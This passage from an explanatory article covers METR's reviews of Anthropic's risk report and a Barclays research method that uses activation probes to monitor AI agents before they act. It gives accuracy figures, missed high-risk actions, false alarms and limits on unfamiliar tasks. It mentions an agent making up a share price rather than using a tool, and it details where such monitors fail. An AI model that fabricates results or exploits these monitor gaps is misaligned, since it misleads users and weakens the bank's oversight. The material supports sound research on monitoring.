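Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR says that it changed some wording after feedback from Anthropic but none of its conclusions. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

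Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive unpublished data, for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so the extra access may not have caused the disagreement. Still, in both reviews METR used unpublished material to form a less favourable view than Anthropic's on an important point.

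### What the Barclays analysts built

Banks use language models made by other companies, and US regulators have so far let banks choose their own controls for AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that looks up a share price, sends an email or places a trade. If an agent places the wrong trade, the bank can see this in the log only afterwards.

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater work on quantitative analytics at Barclays in New York, where Shater is head of Risk AI/ML. Their method, set out in *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of Agentic AI Tool Use* (2026), checks the model's internal activity just before it acts:

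1. The software takes the conversation so far, leaving out whatever the agent is about to write.
2. It runs the model and averages the activations over the last 32 tokens, in four or six chosen layers.
3. Sparse autoencoders turn these averages into features.
4. One probe uses the features to estimate whether the next step needs a tool. Another estimates whether the next tool action carries low, medium or high risk.
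5. A set of rules then allows the action, sends it for review or blocks it.

For example, the rules might pause the agent if the first probe indicates that it needs a tool but the agent plans to answer without one. This could happen when an agent makes up a share price instead of looking it up.

The analysts tested the probes on two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained the probes on recorded agent tasks from the chip company NVIDIA. The recordings show at each step whether the correct next action was to use a tool. The analysts assigned the risk levels themselves, using keywords. Looking something up was low risk, creating a file was medium, and changing a password, sending an email or running code was high.

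When the user asked for Tesla's income statement in one recorded conversation about company finances, the probe estimated an 88% chance that the agent needed a tool. The estimate fell to 20% on the next step, a follow-up to the same request.

### How well the monitor worked

The analysts also trained probes directly on the raw activations, without sparse autoencoders. The raw probes were more accurate on NVIDIA's tasks:

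| What the probe predicted | Model | Accuracy using features | Accuracy using raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool was needed | GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Whether a tool was needed | Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Level of risk | GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Level of risk | Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% |

In the GPT-OSS test of features, the probe rated the risk of tool actions with 90.3% accuracy. That is barely better than rating every action low risk, which would have been right 88.8% of the time because 876 of the 987 actions were low risk. Of the 69 high-risk actions, the probe identified 49 and rated 17 as low risk. A bank would care much more about those 17 errors than about the overall accuracy.

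False alarms would also be a problem. For GPT-OSS, the first probe wrongly indicated a need for a tool on 225 of the 966 steps that didn't need one. If the bank paused the agent each time, its staff would have to review nearly a quarter of the steps on which the agent was right to answer directly. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more steps that did need a tool.

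When the analysts replayed tasks with GPT-OSS, the model failed to use a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. The analysts see this as evidence that the model's internal state often indicates that it needs a tool, even when it answers without one.

The probes may have detected patterns in the text of the conversation rather than anything about the model's decision. They were trained on labels that record what the task required, and the activations contain a great deal of information about the text. A probe could therefore learn that requests full of figures usually need a tool. The features the probes relied on most are consistent with this explanation. For GPT-OSS, they included features labelled "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". The analysts compared probes on features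 with probes on raw activations, but they could also have trained a classifier on the words of the conversation alone. If that classifier did as well as the probes, there would be little reason to look inside the model.

The labels matter because they are the main argument for using sparse autoencoders. Tatsat and Shater accept that the raw probes predict better on these tasks, but argue that a bank needs to know what set off a warning so that it can audit the monitor and investigate failures. This is the same dispute as the one between Rudin and her opponents, and here the sparse autoencoder probes are about 6 to 10 percentage points worse at detecting the need for a tool. The labels may not help the bank much in return. An auditor would learn little from being told that an agent was stopped because of "numbers and numerical data". The risk probe's labels are more helpful, since several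 of Gemma's concern passwords and logging in, although the keywords for high risk also included passwords.

To check whether the features mattered, the analysts set some of them to zero and ran the probe again. Removing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer on four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed one answer in ten. Removing random features had almost no effect.

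This test changed only the probe's input and did not intervene on the language model, which ran as before. It therefore shows which features the monitor depends on, but cannot show which features made the agent use a tool. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and leave testing the agent to future work. A bank could use their method to explain why its monitor raised an alarm, but not why the agent was about to act.

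The monitor also had trouble on unfamiliar tasks. On a public benchmark, without retraining, the first probe matched the correct answer 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The risk probe did worse. In one example about share trading, it correctly rated placing an order as high risk, with a probability of 98%, but gave the same rating to looking up the order and checking the account, which only read information. Users would soon ignore a monitor that rated every step of a trading conversation as dangerous.

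### Why a bank needs access to the model

The system does not appear to be in real use. The analysts describe how they imagine it would work in deployment, and Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls it a "research setup". The analysts' 2025 paper says such methods are not yet widely known or implemented in financial systems. The paper also notes that its views are not necessarily those of Barclays.

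A bank that wanted to use such a probe would need the model's activations. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally let customers send text to their leading models and receive text back, which is enough to test the outputs or try counterfactual changes to a prompt, but not to run a probe. Tatsat and Shater could run theirs because OpenAI and Google have published the weights of GPT-OSS and Gemma, so anyone can download these models and record their activations.

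The bank would also need sparse autoencoders trained for its particular model. The analysts used public ones and warn that features may change when a developer updates the model or trains the autoencoder differently. The bank might then have to relabel a "password security" warning or retrain the probe.

A bank therefore has to choose between an open model that its own staff can examine and a closed one that may be more capable but whose activations only the developer can see. If it picks the closed model, it could ask the developer to run the probes and pass on the warnings. It would then have to rely on the developer, much as the Austrian energy supplier that bought its credit scores from KSV1870 had to rely on the seller to explain them.
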